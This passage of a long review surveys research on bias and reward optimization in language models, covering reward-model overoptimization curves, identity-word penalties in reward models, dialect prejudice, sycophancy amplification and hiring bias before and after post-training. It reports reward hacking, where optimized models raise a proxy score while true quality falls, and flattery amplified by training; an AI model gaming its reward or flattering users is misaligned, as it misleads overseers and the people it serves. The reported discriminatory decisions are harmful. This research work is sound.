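A filter can also do severe damage while barely raising the average loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token by more than −(ln ε)/n on a text of n tokens. Suppose a filter accepts a text about female actors only once in 100 million tries. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 18.4/100, or about 0.18. This raises perplexity by at most about 20%, even though the system would almost never write about an actress. So although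 a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, a small gap doesn't rule out severe bias.

### Overoptimization in reward models

Neither team measured how human-rated quality changes as the pressure on a score increases step by step. That requires an enormous number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a model stand in for people:

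1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" reward model.
2. The gold model compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons.
4. They optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded what happened to the gold score.

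The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Xu and colleagues' filtering uses the same procedure with a different score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

As a measure of how far optimization had moved the model, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become than it was at the start. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

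- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization increases R at first, and β describes how much the proxy's errors reduce that gain later. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) = 2, where it equals α²/(4β) = 1.

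| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which is unusually good evidence for a curve fitted to experimental data.

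One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34, compared with 0.48. Individual questions are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in averages. For this question, the top answer out of 30,000, about a pothole, had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

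Larger proxies and those trained on more comparisons withstood optimization better, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, and the larger did not overoptimize more than the smaller. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, several agents did overoptimize more when they were larger.

They attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for instance, a proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Perspective has a similar problem with machine-written text.

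### Newer work on the curves

The pattern also appears beyond the original setup. Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits results from these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

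Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback each time, would add βd ln k to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation. Overoptimization shrank as the reward models got closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and repeated rounds did not eliminate the problem.

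Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of data. They proved that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They then checked the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. If data is the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

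These results assume that the gold score measures what people want. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out a second problem, a mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Aouad and colleagues account for random errors in the labels but not for consistent bias. The labels on African American English are consistently biased, so the curves don't cover that problem.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes biased labels, using flattery as the example. It assumes no limits on data or model capability, so the learned reward matches the raters' preferences as closely as it can. If raters tend to favor answers that agree with them, the reward does too, and optimization can then amplify the tendency. Amplification depends on the average difference in reward between answers that agree and answers that correct. A preference for agreement in most pairs isn't enough, because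 a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak ones for agreement. This is a closer parallel to the dialect findings than the gold-model experiments are, though it involves no social group.

### Whether detoxification is overoptimization

In both lines of research, developers optimized text against a score that a machine had learned from human judgments, and the score became less informative as they did so. But overoptimization means that what the score is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Perspective's score is meant to measure toxicity as people judge it, and human-rated toxicity kept falling in Welbl and colleagues' experiments. A year before Gao and colleagues published their curves, Welbl and colleagues suspected that further optimization might bring only side effects, but they didn't optimize far enough to find out.

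The model got worse at handling text by and about certain groups, which the score had never measured. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of an incomplete target better than it fits a curve that rises and then falls. The mistaken labels made the problem worse because the methods could improve the score by suppressing language it should not have penalized.

The harm can also begin before the average rating peaks. If 95 users in 100 find a model 10 points better and the other five find it 40 points worse, the average still rises by 7.5 points. A developer who stopped at the top of Gao and colleagues' curve would stop too late for those five. To detect the harm, someone has to measure the worst-off group separately, as with the blond men in CelebA. The harm also doesn't take much optimization. Xu and colleagues chose the best of ten continuations, which corresponds to a KL divergence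 of 1.4, while Gao and colleagues went up to about 10.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) found a milder version of this problem in systems that choose an action for each person and learn from the resulting reward. In one test on income data, optimizing the average reward raised it from 0.498 to 0.902 for one gender and from 0.501 to 0.737 for the other, widening the gap from 0.003 to 0.165. Both groups still gained, whereas the detoxified models got worse at handling the language of some groups.

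The 2021 detoxification experiments came before Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves, but they weren't the first sign of the general problem. Gao and colleagues say people had often observed overoptimization without measuring it carefully. The 2021 papers' more distinctive contribution was to show that optimizing a learned score can hurt a minority while still improving what the score is meant to measure.

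Gao and colleagues do not cite either of the 2021 papers or the work of Dixon, Sap or Gehman. They list GeDi-style steering among the kinds of optimization still to be explored, although Xu and colleagues had already increased GeDi's strength step by step and recorded the damage. The two research communities were connected, however. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 DeepMind paper on training a chatbot with human feedback, and six of its authors had also worked on the detoxification study with Welbl.

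## Direct inspection of reward models

Gao and colleagues studied reward models by optimizing language models against them. A more direct method is to give a reward model some text and read the score, which anyone can do with openly released models. Researchers who did this found very low scores for words such as "homosexuals" and compared them to the older fault in hate-speech detectors. Their paper mentions earlier fairness findings, which most of the alignment papers discussed so far ignored.

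### Learning from pairs of answers

A reward model is usually a language model that its developer has altered to output a single number, r, for a question and an answer. Most developers fit these scores to people's choices between pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model scores two answers about removing a wine stain 2.0 and 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, it predicts that people will prefer the first answer 82% of the time. Training penalizes each prediction by −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.20 if the person chose the first answer and 1.70 if they chose the second, in which case training moves the scores closer together. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score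 would not change them, and a 3 from one reward model can't be meaningfully compared with a 3 from another.

Each pair records which answer people preferred, but not why. Imagine 100 pairs in which exactly one answer contains the word "gay", and people reject that answer in 80 of them because it is an insult. A crude reward model that scores answers only by whether they contain the word fits these data best when σ(d) = 0.2, where d is the number of points it adds for the word. That gives d = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so a friendly sentence about a gay neighbor loses as many points as an insult. A real reward model takes the whole answer as input and can learn to recognize insults, so its penalty for the word should be smaller, but it may not disappear.

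### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for preferences like this in ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All ten ranked high on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

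Two reward models from the same developer scored tokens quite differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. "Blacks" was among the 22 lowest-scoring tokens, just above "killers". The model built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary.

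These plural nouns for groups of people scored below nearly all other tokens. They are odd answers to the question, but so are most tokens, so oddness alone doesn't explain such low scores. The researchers also compared the models with EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" ranked about 200th among more than 7,000 items on the website but averaged 6,591st across the reward models. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they see pictures with the items, but the gap is very large.

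One Gemma-based model seems to penalize the word "Jews" in any answer, so the low scores probably don't mean that the models rate these groups as bad. If they did, the words should score well as answers to a question about the *worst* thing ever. But when Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring strings of two or three tokens, "Jews" turned up in the results for both the greatest and the worst thing. They call this "linguistic erasure" and suggest that reward models may avoid such words to satisfy a harmlessness objective.

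### What the comparison with hate-speech detectors establishes

The 2025 paper compares the low scores to the false alarms of hate-speech detectors, citing Dixon and colleagues and Sap and colleagues, and the resemblance is clear enough. It also says the low scores "likely stem" from training data in which identity groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers.

That explanation is still a conjecture. Christian and colleagues did not count identity words in the preference data or retrain a model on balanced data, as Dixon and colleagues had done with their classifier. They note that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a reward model's behavior to any particular choice by its developer. Some scores also need another explanation. "Pathologist" got the same low score as "blacks" in the Gemma-based model, and it is hard to see how insults in the training data could account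 for that. The fairness findings came first and the later researchers used them, but the case has not yet passed the mechanism check.

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the data explanation, though for a related bias. The researchers trained reward models on public preference data, then put short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of otherwise identical answers. One model, trained on upvotes from a Reddit forum for legal advice, preferred the answer with "I am a woman." to the one with "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and "I am black." to "I am white." about 79% of the time. It also nearly always preferred an answer with any of these statements to the same answer without one.

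The bias appeared with all seven base models that Kumar and colleagues tried on the legal data, so they attributed it to the data. Adding modified examples to the training data reduced the bias. This supports the idea that a reward model can learn from preference data to react to identity words. But here the words *raised* the score, so the direction of the bias evidently depends on the dataset.

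### Values inherited from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" led to a second study. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used word lists from psychology for agency (such as "success" and "ability") and communion (such as "family" and "friendship"). Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

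The same split was already present in the language models on which developers had built the reward models. To compare two language models directly, the researchers gave each token a score of

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The logarithms measure how strongly the two models disagree, and the first factor keeps tokens that neither would ever write from dominating the list. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens. "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

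Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both others after that much training. Two reward models from another group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

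As with the shortcuts in image classifiers, several rules fit the training data about equally well, and here the base model influences which one the reward model learns. The low scores of identity words might therefore have a second source, inheritance from the base model, though the 2026 study did not test those words. Its result is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding, because a dataset can introduce a bias into every reward model while the base model affects how strong the bias becomes.

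### Benchmark scores and stereotypes

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) asked whether models that do well on RewardBench, which measures chat quality, reasoning and broad safety, also avoid stereotypes. They tested 27 models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores. Those 24 included 11 language models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model, but researchers can calculate an implied reward from how training changed the language model's probabilities.

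The stereotype test came from StereoSet, a dataset in which each item gives a short context and several continuations, including one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The table shows how often Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded reward models, scored the contradicting continuation higher. The percentages are converted from the log-odds in the paper.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Preferred the anti-stereotype |
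|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The total of 49% is nearly neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

Across the 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a rank correlation of 0.56), and religious ones too (0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The correlations for race and religion may have little to do with the benchmark, because they vanished within families of models built on the same base. The base model predicted stereotype avoidance better than benchmark rank did, which is consistent with the study of inherited values.

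An earlier paper, *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025), was more optimistic. It compared average rewards across demographic groups for eight top-ranked reward models and found significant differences in all of them, but concluded that the best performers were also the fairest. It singled out two models, one of which was the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth, ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes, although it was close to neutral in another test that only swapped "he" and "she". A developer could honestly report that ArmoRM is fair or that it is biased, depending on the test.

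Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to prefer irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes best of the five models, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, it mostly chose the relevant sentence, and it no longer preferred anti-stereotypes overall.

### Dialect bias

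*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models penalize African American English. Maarten Sap, who helped with the study, had shown in 2019 that hate-speech data penalized the dialect. The researchers used software to translate the questions and answers in 1,843 RewardBench items into African American English, then gave both versions to 17 reward models.

On average, the reward models chose the better answer 4 percentage points less often when the text was translated into African American English, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of the same text. They favored answers in mainstream English even when the question was in African American English, so training on these scores would discourage a chatbot from replying in the user's dialect. It is less clear whether users would want such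 replies, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy.

Speakers of the dialect had judged most of the translation software's grammar rules acceptable, but reviewers rated the naturalness of its respelled text only about 3 out of 5, so the reward models may partly have been penalizing awkward writing. When Mire and colleagues instead used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets, six models preferred the mainstream version and nine preferred African American English, often only slightly. Unlike the text these models normally score, the human-written pairs had no question attached, so neither experiment shows how the models would treat natural conversation in the dialect.

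*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found a less consistent bias. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a standard English and an African American English version of each reasoning problem. Eight had a significant average preference for one dialect, but the preferred dialect varied by subject. Scores were higher in standard English for algorithm problems and slightly higher in African American English for logic and planning problems. All the effects were small.

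Elle also tried the one-word method, with nearly the same question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored *higher* on average than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". Someone who ran only this test might have concluded that the reward models consistently favored the dialect. The words don't match in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to the question, but the same difficulty arises when inferring from the low score of "homosexuals" how a reward model would treat a paragraph about gay history. Researchers need to compare full answers that differ only in the group they mention.

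### Whether the bias reaches the trained model

Developers usually limit how far a language model can move from its starting point while it learns from a reward model. In theory, the best result of such training is

π_new(y) ∝ π_base(y) × e^(β·r(y))

where π_base(y) is the original probability of answer y and β sets the strength of training. With β = 1, the penalty of 1.39 points from the example with the word "gay" would make an answer a quarter as likely as before, relative to an otherwise equal answer. But if the original model would almost never give that answer, the penalty changes hardly anything. Few chatbots would answer "homosexuals" when asked for the greatest thing ever, so its low score matters only if the penalty carries over to answers that a chatbot might really write.

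In one study, a reward model's strong bias did not carry over to the language model trained with it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested an open reward model called Starling on 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Of the 181 countries used as possible answers, only Morocco ranked above the United States on average. For countries in Gallup polls, Starling's ranking closely matched the opinions of American adults. Yet the language model trained with Starling showed little sign of this ranking, and its own ranking resembled its base model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries rarely came up in training, so the reward model had no chance to change the answers. The result comes from one small model, and they did not test the explanation by adding such questions to the training.

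OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

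The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, where goblins increased by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples probably reinforced the habit. A reward signal that favors a few words can therefore affect a deployed chatbot, even outside the setting where the reward applied. Unlike opinions about countries, creature metaphors must have come up often enough in training for the reward to act on them. People also noticed the goblins because there were too many, whereas they would have had to notice missing content if a reward had made a chatbot mention gay people less often.

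A bias can also grow because it tends to accompany good answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with language models deliberately built so that their better answers also tended to be biased. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, standing in for human judges, mostly preferred the better answers, and optimizing for its choices amplified both quality and bias. People made similar choices in a separate survey. The amplified biases included sexism and brand promotion. The example with the word "gay" is the reverse, since the word accompanied bad answers and training would suppress it, but in both cases the labels don't record why an answer won.

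The bias grew even under reward models that showed no preference for it in a separate test, because they still chose the better answers, and bias was linked to quality. Inspecting a reward model would therefore not always reveal that it can increase bias. The remedies that Hahm and colleagues tried either failed or reduced the bias but also reduced quality. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such a link.

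### Open models as a guide to commercial ones

Commercial developers mostly keep their reward models private. The open ones in these studies are mostly small, with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and many were trained on overlapping public datasets. A company with more data and newer base models may have removed some of these biases or introduced others. The training method may matter too. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study, the models trained by DPO were close to neutral on gender stereotypes, unlike most of the dedicated reward models.

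*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models have persistent biases, including a preference for the writing styles of familiar language models. The researchers removed some of these biases but not all.

OpenAI found the cause of the goblin references by comparing the rewards for answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The same comparison would work for "gay", "Muslim" or "Black", and a company could run it on full answers using its own reward models. In its account, OpenAI reports results only for creature words.

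## Matched comparisons before and after training against bias

A company that finds a bias in its reward model will probably try to train the bias away and then rerun the test. A better result may mean that the bias is gone, that it remains in cases the test doesn't cover, or that the training overcorrected and created the opposite bias. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers compare models before and after such training, using inputs that differ only in a dialect, a name or a stated group.

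### Word vectors without a gender direction

Before chatbots, language software commonly represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. The vectors also pick up stereotypes. One widely used set completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Researchers measured the gender bias of a word w by its projection on the difference between two other vectors:

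bias(w) = w · (he − she)

A 2016 debiasing method set this projection to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "queen". In 2018, a team led by Jieyu Zhao, who had earlier studied the cooking photographs, trained new vectors that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether debiased word vectors still contained gender information. They took the 500 words with the strongest original bias toward each gender and used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time for the 2016 method and 85.6% for the 2018 method, compared with about 50% by chance. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9% for the 2016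 method and 96.5% for the 2018 method, compared with more than 98% on ordinary vectors.

Suppose, for example, that each word has only two numbers, its gender projection and how closely it relates to looking after people. "Nurse" is (−0.5, 0.9), "caregiver" is (−0.4, 0.8) and "captain" is (0.5, −0.7). Debiasing deletes the first number. The second still puts "nurse" close to "caregiver" and far from "captain", so anyone who knows which gender people associate with caregivers can guess which gender they associate with nurses and captains.

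"Nurse" and "caregiver" belong together because both jobs involve care, and vectors that separated them would be of little use. The clusters show that software could still infer gender from the vectors, but not that it would discriminate. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé classifier trained on biased hiring decisions would favor men through such neighboring words, but they did not build one to test this.

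Both debiasing methods directly reduced the quantity that researchers used to measure bias, so a good score afterwards was almost guaranteed. This is a clear example of a wrong target, because the methods did what their designers specified, but the specification covered only one symptom of bias.

### Dialect and stated attitudes

Developers mostly correct bias in chatbots by training on human feedback, and they usually check the result by asking the model about a group directly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used a less direct test. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes "I be" to "I am". They put each version into prompts such as "a person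 who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities a model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". No prompt mentioned race. A second set of tweets, not in matched pairs, gave broadly the same results.

The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They compared the results with a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe ethnic groups. The adjectives that the models associated with the dialect were less favorable than those that people had chosen for African Americans in any of the studies, including the one from 1933. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the models' answers were much more favorable. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, the top adjectives were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when it used the dialect without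 naming the group.

The dialect also affected decisions. The models linked its speakers more with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and less with psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text showed that a general dislike of dialects or mistakes could not adequately explain the stereotypes. No real court would decide a case on one tweet, so the percentages are weak evidence about actual trials, but some employers' software already analyzes applicants' social media posts.

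To see what training with human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, which had this training, with its predecessor GPT-3, which did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the openly stated stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favorability of the dialect stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance.

Hofmann and colleagues write in their abstract that human feedback worsens the discrepancy between covert and overt stereotypes. The gap did widen, because the stated attitudes improved. In their discussion, they also claim that models trained with human feedback show *stronger* covert prejudice. This comparison doesn't support that claim, but it can't rule it out either, because it used only nine prompts per model and GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in other ways. The best reading is that the training improved the answers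 to direct questions and left the dialect prejudice roughly unchanged. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

### Word associations that grew stronger

GPT-4 does very well on ordinary bias tests. On one benchmark, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when the given information couldn't settle a question, such as which of two people had been lazy at work. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models a task adapted from psychology, in which the model gets a list of words and writes one of two group labels next to each.

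In one example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" next to each of fourteen school subjects. It gave "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The bias score adds the share of each group's words that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1, which here gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A random assignment scores about 0 and a perfectly stereotyped one scores 1. In another example, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

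Bai and colleagues also asked models to make decisions that each seemed harmless on their own. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Given a Black and a White job candidate, it was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive job. Across the eight models, decisions followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, although the models favored gay candidates. GPT-4 showed less bias when it considered one person at a time. The researchers suggest that human feedback might contribute to this difference, since it trains models on choices between two options, but they didn't test a model before and after such training.

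In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 before and after post-training, using 9,232 prompts of two kinds. Explicit prompts asked the model how far it agreed that, for instance, "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver". Post-training cut agreement with the explicit stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, where an unbiased model would score about 50%, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

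Sun and colleagues think that the post-trained model reads "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts as colors, so it doesn't apply what it learned about race. Telling the model that the words were colors barely changed its answers (93.6% were stereotyped). Using names that clearly suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, lowered the stereotyped share to 38.5%, which means the model leaned slightly against the White names. In a smaller Llama 3 model, copying in the internal activity produced by the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the share from 97.3% to 71.2%.

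That last experiment is good evidence that the effect shrinks when the model treats the words as race. But if the model treats them as colors, some of the effect may not be about people. English speakers have long used "black" for grief and bad luck, and a model that pairs the color with "agony" may be reproducing that usage. The same may be true of GPT-4's perfect score on the black and white list. Bai and colleagues found a smaller bias when they used African names instead of the word "black".

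*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), draws the sweeping conclusion from this research that alignment training corrects what a model says about groups but not the associations that shape its decisions. (Lehr owns equity in a company that works on debiasing.) That describes the dialect results fairly well but doesn't fit Llama 3, whose color-word association grew after post-training and whose answers about names leaned the other way.

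### Hiring decisions in ten pairs of models

The largest before-and-after comparison is Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. It covers 29 models and 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of American employment. The researchers built the test as follows:

1. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public data on the skills, education and experience that the job requires.
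2. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. A block near the top stated these facts openly.
3. They drew 400 pairs of résumés per occupation, always from two different candidates, and asked each model which person to hire. This gave 70,800 decisions per model.
4. They fitted a regression that estimates how much each qualification and each group label adds to the logarithm of the odds of being hired.

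Nine of the models were base models and 20 had gone through post-training. Every post-trained model favored women over otherwise identical men, and all but two favored Black candidates over White ones. Results for disability varied by model, with a small penalty on average.

To isolate the effect of post-training, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their base models (two share the same base). Post-training increased the advantage for female candidates by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

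These percentages look large because the starting values were tiny. The table converts the paper's coefficients into two more familiar quantities: how often a model would pick the first candidate over an otherwise identical second one, and how many extra years of education would have the same effect on the decision.

| Comparison | Picked, base | Picked, post-trained | Years of education, base | Years of education, post-trained |
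|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman over man | 50.6% | 53.2% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black over White | 50.5% | 52.4% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled over not disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

The 396% increase means about 26 more women hired per 1,000 choices between otherwise identical candidates. That difference matters for software that may screen millions of applications, especially if most employers use similar models.

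The last two columns show a rather different pattern. The base models chose almost at random, and their decisions hardly depended on qualifications. Post-training raised the weights on education, experience, grades and skills by between 235% and 352%. The weights on gender and race rose somewhat more, and the weight on disability rose less. Relative to the weight on education, post-training therefore left the advantages of women and Black candidates almost unchanged and reduced the disability penalty. Much of the amplification may come from the models deciding less randomly.

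The base models already slightly favored Black candidates, so the training did not overshoot by turning a prejudice against them into a preference. The models' preference does reverse the pattern found among employers. In earlier experiments with fictitious applications, employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer, while women got 4% more than men. For the post-trained models, the corresponding figures are 9% more for Black applicants, 6% fewer for disabled applicants and 13% more for women. The tasks differ, since an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one of two.

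Wang and colleagues also found that after post-training, models gave more credit for the same general skills if the candidate was female, Black or disabled, but the gain was smallest for disabled candidates. If a résumé listed no work experience, post-training made all three labels less favorable to the candidate, and disabled candidates again fared worst. The disability penalty also grew more in occupations with more disabled workers.

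### Evidence from the training data

Olmo 3 is the only model family in the study with fully open training data. Wang and colleagues had language models classify the 110,295 safety examples in its post-training set, and checked samples of the classifications against human judgments. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The differences were larger among examples about how people see or treat the group, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

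The researchers then measured, at each layer of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, how each label pushed the model toward or away from hiring. On average across layers, post-training shifted the effects of all three labels toward hiring, with the smallest shift for disability. In the final layer, the shift was +0.44 for race and +0.27 for gender, but −0.08 for disability.

This explanation is plausible but hasn't been established. With only three groups, the rankings could easily match by coincidence, and they match only in part. Arguments for equality appear in the data more often in connection with race than with gender, yet across the ten pairs post-training raised the advantage of women more than that of Black candidates. Nobody retrained Olmo with more examples about disability to see if the penalty shrank, though Dixon and colleagues ran a similar test on their toxicity classifier.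 The paired comparison also measures the effect of all post-training, including training to follow instructions, so it can't show that training against bias caused the change.

Black candidates gain in one of the three hiring and dialect studies and lose in the others, probably because the prompts differed in how they conveyed race. Wang and colleagues stated it outright, Hofmann and colleagues conveyed it only through dialect, and Bai and colleagues asked for a choice that didn't look like a test of fairness. Sun and colleagues' idea that a model has to recognize race before it corrects for it would explain much of the difference. However, no study has varied all of these conditions on the same models, and realistic detail in a prompt can bring back a hiring bias that a simpler test misses.

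### Google's image generator

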